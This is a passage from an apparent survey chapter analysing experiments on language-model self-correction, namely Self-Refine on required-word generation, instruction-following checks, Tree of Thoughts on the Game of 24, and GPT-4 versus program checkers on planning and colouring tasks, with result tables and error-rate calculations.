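The model uses the feedback prompt to check which words are missing and whether the sentence makes sense. One example in the prompt has the list "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso", "ride" and the draft "The horse catches the lasso and rides on it." The sample comment lists "animal" as missing and notes that a horse cannot catch a lasso and ride on it. After two revisions, the sentence is "The cowboy catches the horse with a lasso and rides it", and the comment lists no missing words. The sentence still lacks "animal", so the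 examples the researchers wrote to show the model how to check include one that accepts an incomplete sentence.

### Results and the objection to them

| First prompt | Model | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-3.5 | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Original | ChatGPT | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| Original | GPT-4 | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 53.0% | 61.1% |
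| New, asking for all the words | ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 81.8% | 75.1% |

In the original experiment, coverage averaged over the three models rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and 49.7% in successive rounds. The gains for ChatGPT and GPT-4 were statistically significant, but the gain for GPT-3.5 was not. Madaan and colleagues say revision helps because a model with so many words to include is likely to miss some at first and can add them later. They also say that, because many answers are acceptable, revision lets the model explore more of them.

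Oddly, GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, started lowest, at 15%, or about four words from a list of 25. The first prompt probably explains this. It contained ten short captions, each written from a short list of words, followed by the new list, but no instruction to use every word. GPT-4 may have imitated the captions and written something of similar length.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the requirement to include every word first appeared in the feedback prompt, which asks what is missing. They therefore wrote a new first prompt that gives the list, followed by the instruction "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts". With this prompt, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the words in a single call. The original procedure reached 61.1% in the rerun and used seven calls, one for the first answer and two for each of three rounds of self-correction.

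In the sample outputs for the list with the vest and the cupcake, the original prompt produced one sentence, about a toddler on an icy deck, with 16 of the 30 words. The new prompt produced an eleven-sentence paragraph with 29 of them, leaving out only "rest", which a reader could easily overlook.

The word "all" may not account for all of the improvement. The new prompt also asked for a paragraph instead of a sentence and dropped the ten captions, and either change would encourage longer answers. The captions in the original prompt did use all their words, so a model could have inferred the rule from them. But a user could make any of the new prompt's changes before the first attempt, so by the survey's standard, the original experiment does not show that the model improved on its own best first answer.

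A later experiment also suggests that the original prompt lowered GPT-4's coverage. *THOUGHTSCULPT* (2024), which introduces a method for searching through possible revisions, ran Self-Refine on CommonGen-Hard as a comparison. The models received a description of the task before their first attempt. GPT-4 finished with 98.5% coverage and GPT-3.5 with 70.0%. In the original experiment, GPT-4 had finished with 45%. The later experiment may have used newer versions of the models, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 50 points.

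### Why revision lowered the score

The weak first prompt explains why the original gain was so large, but not why coverage fell from 81.8% to 75.1% when the model revised its better answers. On a list of 25 words, the average number missing rose from between four and five to about six.

Coverage can fall because a revision can drop words as well as add them. The previous section's formula for right and wrong answers also applies here, with $r$ as the share of included words that a round drops and $f$ as the share of missing words that it adds. Huang and colleagues used the same model and review prompts in both runs. If the rates were also the same, the scores imply that each round added about 15% of the missing words and dropped about 7% of the included ones. Coverage would then settle near 69%, so the loop would improve an answer that starts at 53% and worsen one that starts at 82%.

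Two runs are just enough to calculate two rates, so they cannot test whether the formula fits. A short sentence and a long paragraph may also lose words at different rates. But the original experiment gives some support to the same conclusion. Its first round added a net 16% of the missing words. If every round had done the same, average coverage would have reached 57.8% after three rounds, but it reached only 49.7%. Either the later comments left out more of the missing words or the revisions dropped some that were already there.

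A program could have prevented the loss by counting how many of the given words each draft contained and returning the one with the most. The final answer then could not contain fewer of them than the first draft. Only approving or rejecting drafts would not have been enough, because even a perfect check would send back a draft with 29 of the 30 words, and the revision might have only 26. The same program could also pick the best of seven independent first drafts, which would use as many calls as the full loop, but Huang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

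### How a model checks its own list

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, mainly tested whether models choose well among their own answers. They also reran several Self-Refine tasks and printed in full one constrained generation example in which the check goes badly wrong.

In the first draft, the owner of a motorcycle walks through a club. The model's comment lists 14 words as missing, but three of them ("club", "owner" and "floor") are in the draft. The model then adds a friend with a basket of fruit. Its next comment lists 13 words as missing, including "fruit", "club" and "owner", which are all present. After another revision, the comment lists 20 words as missing, but 16 of them are present. It also omits "bull", which is still missing and was correctly listed in both earlier comments.

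A longer text seems to have made the check worse, since the share of false entries rose from 3 in 14 to 16 in 20. This is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate a problem, but it shows that a model can fail at a comparison that a short program would get right every time. A false entry can also lead the model to rewrite a good passage to fit in a word that is already there.

### What a word count leaves out

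In the same draft, the owner "performed a quick tricep kiss on the axis of the dance floor". This phrase gets credit for including "tricep", "kiss", "axis" and "floor" even though it makes no sense, because the coverage score doesn't measure coherence.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that revisions on this task mostly just extended the previous text. If a model keeps everything it has written and adds another clause, coverage can only stay the same or rise, even if the model ignores the feedback. When asked to choose between an earlier and a later version, models chose the later one in only 54.7% of cases. A rise in coverage from 29% to 50% is therefore weak evidence that the writing improved.

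The simplest way to get a perfect score is to write "The list contains the following words" followed by the list. The task rules this out by asking for a coherent sentence, but the scoring program, which reliably checks whether the words are present, doesn't check whether the sentence is coherent.

Checking only that every word appears is usually enough for short lists, because a model can easily write a natural sentence about a boat and a harbour. With thirty unrelated words, including them all starts to conflict with writing naturally, and the easiest way to fit in another word is often to attach an irrelevant clause. *THOUGHTSCULPT* therefore adds a second evaluation, in which GPT-4 compares outputs for both coverage and appropriate use of the words. The result of this evaluation is no longer easy to verify, because it depends on a model's judgement.

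Researchers who train models to follow instructions combine the two kinds of check for the same reason. In *VerIF* (2025), programs checked the requirements they could test, such as length, a model judged requirements such as style, and the combined verdict served as a training reward. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval, a common benchmark of program-checked instructions, compared with 76.2% when trained without the programs and 74.7% without the model judge. On CFBench, another benchmark of instructions with several requirements, removing the judge lowered the score from 72.0% to 59.0%, while removing the programs raised it to 73.0%.

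*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduces IFBench, a benchmark of program-checked requirements that models had not seen in training. Most models did worse on these than their results on familiar requirements would suggest, because they had overfitted to a small set. The paper acknowledges a limitation of the benchmark, which is that programs cannot test many of the requirements people actually give to models.

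### Explicit requirements in 2026

Models now include a few required words almost routinely, but they are less reliable when they must meet many different requirements at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 kinds of requirement, from required words to paragraph counts, with 1 to 12 in each prompt. A program checked every requirement.

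The models included all the required words in 98% of cases when that was the only requirement, but in 80% over all prompts. Success rates fell further for requirements that involve counting. The models almost always produced the right number of sentences when that was all the prompt asked for, but only 54% of the time overall. They produced the right number of paragraphs 40% of the time overall. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every requirement in 64.2% of prompts. Its success rate fell below half at seven requirements, while for 12 of the 15 models the rate fell below half at three or fewer.

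Vasileva then asked three models to check and revise their own answers. The share of prompts with every requirement met did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus, but it rose by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of DeepSeek's gain may have come from fixing its formatting. In about a quarter of cases, DeepSeek left out the tags that should mark its final answer, and the program then graded everything it had written. Its answers also tended to meet either all the requirements or none, which suggests a problem with the output as a whole rather than with particular requirements.

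In a test of repeated sampling, three other models each wrote five answers to every prompt, and a prompt counted as solved if the program accepted any of them. Success rose by 22 to 24 points at the number of requirements where sampling helped most. If the five tries had been independent, the gain would have been 51 to 54 points, so the models often failed the same prompts again. The gain can't be compared directly with the gain from self-correction, because the models were different and 22 to 24 points is the peak gain.

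A model may gain little from self-correction because it misses its violations or because it detects them but cannot fix them. The second explanation is less likely for the strongest models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol almost always succeeded when a program reported every violation. Their tasks were different from Vasileva's, but the contrast between the results suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in finding the violations.

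Direct evidence on how well models check a text against its instructions comes from somewhat older models. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 820 texts paired with instructions; 391 met their instructions and 429 violated at least one requirement, such as a word count, a keyword or a tone. They compared five ways of using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, to judge which texts met their instructions.

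| How GPT-4.1 checked the text | Bad texts accepted (of 429) | Good texts rejected (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 347 | 2 |
| Step by step, with an optimised prompt | 41 | 173 |
| Debate between three roles | 117 | 60 |
| Each requirement separately, without code | 81 | 49 |
| Each requirement separately, with code where possible | 23 | 18 |

When asked for an overall verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted 81% of the bad texts. The optimised prompt made it much stricter, but it then also rejected 44% of the good texts. The wording of the prompt had a similar effect on self-correction in maths. Su and colleagues observed that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them.

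The most accurate method has the model split the instruction into separate requirements and write a short Python program for each one that code can test. The model judges tone and topic itself, and a logic solver combines the results. A model is still checking the text, but code does the counting. In the 23 cases where the method wrongly accepted a text, GPT-4.1 had changed the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version met the requirements. Having software pass on the original text directly would avoid this. The method also requires a model that can write good checks. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than simply asking the model for a verdict, partly because the model tried to test topics by searching for a keyword.

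Su and colleagues also used the method to guide revision on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. When the feedback named the violated requirement, the model produced an acceptable text for all nine in fewer than five rounds. When the model was told only that the text had failed, three were still unsolved after 15 rounds and a fourth took 11. The sample is very small, and the checker that gave the feedback also decided when the model had succeeded. But the difference makes sense for this task, because a model revising a text with ten requirements can learn what to change from "the text is 40 words too long" and very little from "wrong".

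## Searching for 24 with Tree of Thoughts

The Game of 24 is Kamoi and colleagues' other example of a verifiable task, and the experiment they cite for it tests the search method Tree of Thoughts. A program can check every requirement of the game, but it can't fully check a sentence that must also make sense.

### The full check

A correct answer must meet three requirements:

1. It is a valid expression, with matching brackets, only the four permitted operations and no division by zero.
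2. It equals exactly 24.
3. It uses each of the given numbers exactly once, and no others.

The main text of *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the check as a test of whether the expression equals 24, as Kamoi and colleagues do.

The program that Stechly and colleagues actually used was stricter. In one of their transcripts, the numbers were 1, 1, 4 and 6, and GPT-4 answered 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. The program rejected this and listed the numbers the answer should have contained. GPT-4 could have fixed the answer by multiplying it by the missing 1.

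GPT-4 had written exactly that, (6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4)) × 1, one turn earlier. But it had put a remark about a previous attempt before the expression, and the program couldn't parse the two together, so it rejected the correct answer as malformed. GPT-4 then dropped the 1 and gave four wrong answers before it solved the puzzle.

The opening prompt may also have contributed to the missing 1. It contained the instruction to use numbers and basic operations to obtain 24, but not the rule that every number must be used exactly once. GPT-4 may already have learned the rule, but the feedback still added a requirement that the opening prompt had left out, as in the experiment with required words.

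Rounding can also cause false rejections. The solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 8 ÷ 3, so the result is slightly below 24. Stechly and colleagues used SymPy, a mathematics library that keeps fractions exact.

### How many answers there are to search

Checking an expression takes three small calculations and a comparison of the numbers used with the numbers given. Finding one that equals 24 is harder. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from what it calls a cursory calculation, that any four numbers allow nearly 13,000 distinct expressions. That looks too high, since there are at most 7,680.

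One can also count the sequences of moves a player could make. On each move, the player combines two of the numbers and replaces them with the result, until one number is left. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has up to six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. That makes at most 36 first moves, then 18 second moves and 6 third moves, or 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences in all. Tree of Thoughts has a language model explore a small part of this tree of moves.

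### The search, step by step

Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023 and tested it on this game, on small crosswords and on creative writing, which has no comparable check. In the Game of 24, an ordinary program runs the search and calls GPT-4 to propose moves and to rate the positions they lead to. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the search could go like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes first moves and lists the numbers that each one leaves. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 6, 9 and 13; and 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13.
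2. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 sees only the remaining numbers and rates their chances of making 24 as sure, maybe or impossible. The right rating for 4, 4 and 10 is "sure", because (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. For 10, 13 and 13 it is "impossible".
3. GPT-4 rates each position three times. The program turns the ratings into scores, keeps the five best positions and discards the rest.
4. GPT-4 proposes and rates second moves from each of the five. Subtracting 4 from 10 in the first position leaves 4 and 6, and so does subtracting 9 from 13 in the second.
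5. The third move, 4 × 6, leaves 24. GPT-4 writes the moves as one expression, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The breadth of a search is the number of positions it keeps after each move. If GPT-4 proposes eight moves from every position, a search with a breadth of five rates up to 8 + 40 + 40 = 88 positions per puzzle. It considers only eight of the 36 possible first moves, so it can miss a solution because GPT-4 didn't propose the right one.

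*Framework of Thoughts* by Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026) later reimplemented the method and includes the original prompts. A prompt for the last step has the model do the full check, which is whether the finished expression uses each input exactly once, uses no other numbers and reaches 24. That prompt includes the puzzle above and its solution as a worked example, so the puzzle can illustrate the method but not test it.

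### Rating an unfinished puzzle

Until the last step, GPT-4 has no finished expression to check, so it has to predict whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, which is harder. With three numbers left, there are 18 × 6 = 108 ways to continue. Finding one that makes 24 is enough to justify "sure", but "impossible" is correct only if all 108 fail.

The rating prompt does not require such a thorough search. Its worked examples contain a few attempted combinations, followed by a judgment based on the size of the numbers. The set 10, 10 and 11 is correctly rated impossible because the numbers are "all too big", and so is 1, 3 and 3 because they are "all too small".

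Two other examples show how rough the method is. The sample text for 5, 7 and 8 contains two combinations, which make 20 and 21, followed by the rating "likely" (the prompt's word for "maybe") on the grounds that the numbers are in a reasonable range. No combination of 5, 7 and 8 makes 24. The numbers 5, 6 and 6 get the same rating after two failed attempts, but they do make 24, as 5 × 6 − 6.

The search can still succeed after such a rating. The notes that accompany the code, PyPI's *tree of thoughts llm*, include a sample run for 4, 5, 6 and 10. The first move, 10 − 4 = 6, leaves 5, 6 and 6, and the next two moves complete the solution. A good position rated "likely" only has to stay among the best five. A wrong "impossible" rating does more damage because it can remove the only route to a solution. Keeping more positions at each step gives some protection against this.

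### Results on 100 hard puzzles

Yao and colleagues used puzzles 901 to 1,000 from a list of 1,362 ordered by how long people take to solve them. They compared the search with several simpler ways of using GPT-4, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Uses ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% | No |
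| Chain of thought | 4.0% | No |
| Majority answer among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% | No |
| Tree search, breadth 1 | 45% | No |
| Tree search, breadth 5 | 74% | No |
| Direct answer with up to 10 rounds of refinement | 27% | Yes, the model learns whether its equation is right |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | Yes, a perfect picker chooses the answer |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | Yes, a perfect picker chooses the answer |

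The first two figures are averages over 100 attempts at each puzzle. For the "best of 100" figures, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the 100 attempts was right.

A short script can supply the ground truth for the last three methods, so a user could get these results in practice. The tree search did much better than all three without using the script to guide it.

A vote helped little because it picks the most common answer, which was wrong for most of these puzzles. Even a perfect picker, which chooses a correct answer whenever there is one, was limited because GPT-4 kept failing on the same puzzles. For 67 of the 100 puzzles, none of the 100 direct answers was correct. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, the formula for repeated sampling predicts that 100 direct answers would have solved more than 99.9% of them, and 100 chains of thought about 98%. Chains of thought were right less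 often on average than direct answers, but they solved 16 more puzzles at least once.

Only the refinement row tests self-correction. Retrying with a checker might have produced much of the rise from 7.3% to 27%. All the correct direct answers came from 33 puzzles, so the average success rate on those puzzles was about 22% per attempt. Ten independent attempts would solve about 30 of them if they were equally hard, and fewer if some were harder than others. The 27% is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 learned anything from its mistakes.

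### Why the survey does not count this as self-correction

Kamoi and colleagues class Tree of Thoughts as generate-and-rank because it never revises a finished answer. More precisely, they class it as feedback-guided decoding, in which a method generates several candidates for each reasoning step and selects the best. When GPT-4 rates a position as impossible, the program drops it. GPT-4 doesn't see the rating again, receives no comment on what went wrong and doesn't try to repair the move.

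The results suggest that GPT-4's judgements of its own proposals were useful. The best evidence is that chain of thought scored 4.0%, while the search with a breadth of one scored 45%. Both follow a single path of three moves without going back, but chain of thought uses whichever move the model writes first, while the search has the model propose several moves and picks the one with the best rating.

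However, the ratings may not explain all of the improvement. In the search, each move has its own prompt, which lists the numbers left, so the model has less to keep track of. The rating prompt also lets the model try combinations, and if one of them makes 24, the model has already solved the rest of the puzzle. A search with random ratings would help separate these effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

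The experiment therefore gives little support to the survey's claim that self-correction works well on verifiable tasks. It shows that a model can make better choices while building an answer, but not whether GPT-4 can find and repair the fault in a finished expression. In the one test of revision, GPT-4 did not do the checking.

### Later runs of the search

The 74% has been somewhat hard to reproduce. According to PyPI, Yao and colleagues ran the original experiment in a notebook and later repeated it with the published code, which solved 69%. They attribute the difference to randomness in GPT-4's output, which is plausible because a gap of five puzzles in 100 is well within chance.

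Fricke and colleagues ran the search on the same 100 puzzles with GPT-4o, a cheaper model, and solved 63%. They then tuned the settings on 200 other puzzles. The tuned search proposed 11 moves at a time instead of 8, but kept only three positions after the second move and rated later positions twice instead of three times. It cost 15% less per puzzle and solved 66%, though the three extra puzzles may be luck.

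Changing how the program ran saved much more time and money. When it made calls one at a time, a puzzle took 782 seconds and cost 29.6 cents. Running calls in parallel and reusing stored results cut this to 22 seconds and 16.1 cents. Stored results help because different moves often lead to the same position, like the two routes to 4 and 6 in the example above, and because positions recur across puzzles.

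### Other ways to spend the same effort

Stechly and colleagues calculate that the search cost $0.74 per puzzle, about as much as 150 chains of thought. For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer each of the same 100 puzzles directly up to 150 times, and a program kept any correct answer. This solved 70% of the puzzles, about as many as the search, and probably cost less, because by Sel and colleagues' count a direct answer is less than half as long as a chain of thought.

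This result is hard to reconcile with the 33% that Yao and colleagues report for the best of 100 direct answers, because 50 more attempts would not normally double the number of solved puzzles. The original prompt contained five worked examples while the later one had none, and GPT-4 may also have changed. Whatever the reason for the gap, the later result shows that repeated sampling with a sound checker can match a search guided by the model's own ratings.

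Stechly and colleagues argue that Tree of Thoughts does well because a conventional search algorithm does the hard part and leaves the model with simple steps. They doubt that this works beyond very small problems. With six numbers instead of four, there would be 90 possible first moves and about 21 million sequences, while checking a finished expression would take only five calculations. A search that kept five positions after each move would cover a far smaller share of the possibilities and would depend more on the model's ratings of those positions.

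Sel and colleagues instead moved the search into the model's own text. Their prompt contains five worked examples of a search, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and GPT-4 then writes out its own search in a single reply. It solved 71% of the puzzles with one call each, while the tree search solved 69% with about 109 calls each. With the same method, Claude 3 solved 68% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 55%, though both solved only 6% when they answered directly.

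Training on such searches helped a weaker model even more. GPT-3.5's success rate rose from 3% to 63% after further training on 900 examples that included the search, but only to 12% after training on 900 ordinary step-by-step solutions. This fits Tsui's finding that models learn to correct themselves from examples that contain mistakes and recoveries.

In such a search, GPT-4 also has to notice when it has reached 24. In 3 of the 100 puzzles, it found a solution but kept searching instead of giving it as the answer. In another 4, it had the right steps but failed to combine them into a correct expression. When the researchers wrote out the final answer by hand in these cases, the score rose to 78%. They say Tree of Thoughts had the same help, although the program returns a complete expression in the published code's sample run.

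## GPT-4 against a program as the checker

Stechly and colleagues directly tested whether GPT-4 can find the fault in a finished answer, which Tree of Thoughts never required it to do. They ran the same correction loop on four verifiable tasks, once with GPT-4 checking its own answers and once with a program as the checker.

### Four tasks and one loop

The Game of 24 experiments used the same 100 hard puzzles that Yao and colleagues had used. A program checked the form of each expression, its value and the numbers used.

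For graph colouring, Stechly and colleagues generated 100 small networks and told GPT-4 the smallest number of colours that would work for each. The program checked whether the two ends of every line had different colours. The researchers don't mention counting the colours in their description of this check, but they scored colourings with too many colours as wrong.

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges a few blocks into specified stacks. It holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. An answer is a plan that lists the moves in order. The checker is VAL, an existing program that follows the plan from the starting position and checks whether every move is allowed and the last one reaches the goal.

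Mystery Blocksworld has the same puzzles with the actions and relations renamed. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The prompt gives all the rules in these terms, so a program can check a plan as before.

In each round, GPT-4's prompt included all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The loop ended when the checker accepted an answer or after 15 rounds, in which case the last answer counted. When the program was the checker, it gave one of three kinds of feedback: right or wrong, the first error, or every error. The Game of 24 had only the first two kinds because it is too simple for a separate list of every error.

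Stechly and colleagues also tried repeated sampling, in which GPT-4 answered the original question from scratch up to 15 or 25 times and the program kept any correct answer. Finally, they took a majority vote over 15 answers.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
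| Program, verdict only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Program, every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 fresh attempts with the program | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts with the program | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Majority vote over 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-checking lowered the score on three of the four tasks, while the program raised it on all four. Each task had only 100 problems, so the drop from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24 is just two puzzles and means little. The drop from 16% to 2% in graph colouring is too large to be luck. In Blocksworld, self-checking raised the score by 15 points, though the program raised it by up to 47.

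### How often GPT-4 misjudged an answer

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's checking separately by having it judge a mixture of right and wrong answers. They constructed most of the answers themselves, for example by changing one number in a correct expression.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) |
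| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer. Its overall accuracy was 72.4% and 79.6% respectively, and it was this high only because most of the answers were wrong. A checker that rejected every answer would have scored 76.4% and 79.4%.

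The Blocksworld figures are less certain than the others. A breakdown by type of plan in Stechly and colleagues' appendix implies that GPT-4 accepted 49 (14.2%) of the wrong plans.

GPT-4's comments were worse than its verdicts. When it judged 100 correct colourings, it invented a line between two points in 72 cases and misstated a point's colour in 29. Forty of its own Blocksworld plans contained an impossible move. It rejected 25 of these, but never correctly identified both the first impossible move and what was wrong with it. In the Game of 24, it often suggested a wrong solution. For 2, 5, 8 and 11, it proposed (11 − 2) × 5 + 8, which equals 53.

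One of the published Blocksworld transcripts shows how such errors combine. The goal was a stack with orange at the bottom, then red, blue and yellow. GPT-4's first plan failed because it tried to pick up the red block from under two others. GPT-4 rejected the plan but gave a false reason, that the blue block was on top of the yellow one. It found the fault in its second plan. It then accepted a third plan, in which every move was possible but the stack ended up in the wrong order, with red at the bottom, then blue, orange and yellow.

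### What the error rates imply

How far one can trust an accepted answer depends on the checker's error rates and on how many of the answers are right to begin with. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

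In the Game of 24, 5% of the answers are right ($p$), and GPT-4 accepts 79.3% of the right ones ($a$) and 10.4% of the wrong ones ($b$). Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts about 40 of the 50 right ones and about 99 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 29% of the accepted answers are right, even though GPT-4 judged 87% of the test expressions correctly. Wrong answers outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, so accepting even a tenth of them lets through more wrong answers than right ones. For 90% of accepted answers to be right, GPT-4 would have to accept fewer than 0.5% of the wrong ones.

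Checking helps only if the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate ($a$) than wrong ones ($b$). In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of right answers and 6.5% of wrong ones. If 16% of colourings are right, only about 11% of the accepted ones will be. GPT-4 accepted only five right colourings, so the gap between the two rates could be chance, but its approval was clearly no use as a sign of a good answer.

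The formula also helps explain why Blocksworld was the exception, since right answers were common there and GPT-4 rarely rejected one. It accepted 53 of its own 55 valid plans and 17 of its 45 invalid ones. With a starting accuracy of 40%, about 63% of accepted plans should be right, fairly close to the 55% that the loop achieved.

### Why the loop did worse than predicted

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 did much worse than its error rates as a checker would predict. If every round were an independent attempt with a 5% chance of being right, GPT-4 would accept an answer in about 14% of rounds, and 89% of puzzles would end with an accepted answer within 15 rounds. Since 29% of those answers would be right, the loop should solve about 26% of the puzzles, but it solved 3%.

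One reason is that some puzzles are much harder than others. The formula for repeated tries has the same weakness. It predicts that 15 fresh attempts with a perfect checker will solve $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54%, of the puzzles, but the observed figure was 28%. Suppose instead that GPT-4 has a one-in-six chance on 30 of the puzzles and no chance on the other 70. Its average is still 5%, and 15 fresh attempts solve 28%, as observed. With this division, the prediction for self-checking falls from 26% to about 18%. The division is too crude to match the result for 25 attempts, but it suggests that differences in difficulty explain only part of the shortfall.

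GPT-4 also judged its own answers less accurately than the constructed ones. Its verdict was correct for only 71 of 100 expressions it had written. If about five of the 100 expressions were right, as in the main experiment, it must have accepted at least 24 of the 95 wrong ones, or 25%. One likely reason is that a model that makes an arithmetic mistake while writing an expression tends to repeat it while checking. If GPT-4 accepts 25% of wrong answers and the puzzles are divided as before, the prediction falls to about 12%.

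The checking prompt probably also made the task harder for GPT-4. As published, it requires GPT-4 to check whether an expression uses only the given numbers, but doesn't list them. GPT-4 could calculate the value of 6 ÷ (1 ÷ 4), but couldn't tell from the prompt that the puzzle contained another 1.

The remaining difference may come from the feedback. Failed attempts stayed in the prompt whichever checker was used, and the loop still solved 36 to 38% of the puzzles with the program, so the old attempts alone can't explain most of the difference. With GPT-4 as the checker, the prompt also accumulated false corrections, which the next attempt could repeat. Graph colouring shows a similar shortfall. The loop scored 2%, while the error rates predict about 13% if later attempts had been as good as the first.

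### Fresh attempts against feedback

Fresh attempts checked by the program did about as well as the loop with feedback on three of the tasks. In graph colouring, for example, 15 fresh attempts solved 40% of the problems and the loop solved 34 to 38%. In the Game of 24, the loop solved 8 to 10 more puzzles than 15 fresh attempts, but 25 fresh attempts solved more than the loop.

Comparing 15 rounds with 15 fresh attempts favours the loop, because the loop's prompt grows each round. If each attempt and its feedback are together about as long as the original question, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120 times the length of the question over a full loop. With 25 fresh attempts, it reads only 25 times that length, although it writes ten more answers.

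Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Taking a majority vote over the same number of guesses, without a checker, brought almost no gain, which supports their conclusion. They say the amount of detail in the feedback made very little difference, and they regard the model mainly as a source of ideas.

In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. For example, GPT-4 might be told that the hand can't pick up the red block at step 7 because something is on top of it, which suggests an obvious repair. The equivalent feedback in Mystery Blocksworld, where objects "crave" each other, contains the same information but didn't help. GPT-4 apparently could use a precise correction only when it came in familiar terms.

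### Is checking easier for a language model?

Many people expect self-correction to work because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

Stechly and colleagues argue that checking being easier than solving shouldn't matter for a language model to the extent that it works by "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles its training data. Complexity theory counts the steps in a procedure, and a shorter procedure is no easier for a model that doesn't carry it out.

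Their best evidence comes from Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld in which the moves have different names. A procedure for checking plans works equally well whatever the moves are called, but GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of correct plans in the ordinary version and 97.1% in the disguised one. Its arithmetic was also uneven. When asked only for the value of an expression, it was right for 84.4% of expressions that equalled 24 and 60.3% of random ones. This gap is weaker evidence, because random expressions may involve more awkward fractions. It is more telling that accuracy on the random expressions fell to 48.8% when the prompt also asked whether the value was 24.

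A model might be able to carry out the procedure if it writes out the steps, in which case the number of steps would matter again. Stechly and colleagues' follow-up supports this for the Game of 24. When they asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, false acceptance fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and false rejection from 20.7% to 4.3%. The full loop then solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%, close to the 38% it solved with the program as the checker. The new prompt also listed the puzzle's numbers, so written reasoning may not account for all of the improvement. With the new prompt, GPT-4's checks were 17 times as long and cost more than twice as much.

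The same change had little effect on the other tasks. The score went from 2% to 0% in graph colouring, from 55% to 53% in Blocksworld, and from 0% to 5% in Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60.2% of right answers. Even so, its new error rates imply that about 41% of the colourings it accepted should have been right, so its performance on constructed answers again poorly predicted its performance in the loop.

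Lu and colleagues provide some support for the complexity argument. Averaged over many models, checking brought larger gains on sudoku and 3-SAT, where a short check exists, than on matrix multiplication, where they see no such shortcut. Stav and colleagues' 2026 satisfiability experiments also lend the argument some support. Models therefore seem to check answers somewhat better when the task is easier to check in theory, but a particular model with a particular prompt may still check them badly.

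### Checking a plan one move at a time

The prompt and the model also contributed a lot to GPT-4's failures in Blocksworld. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning Google model from 2024. They argue that planning suits self-correction because the problem includes explicit rules that a model can apply to each move in turn.

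Their prompt gives the model the formal definition of every move. For each move in the plan, without skipping any, the model must copy out the conditions the move requires, decide whether they hold, and write down the resulting position. If the model finds a fault, it writes a new plan with the old plans and reviews in its context, for up to ten rounds. In the best version, the model reviews each plan five times and takes a majority vote.

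| Task and checker | No checking | One review per plan | Five reviews and a vote | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
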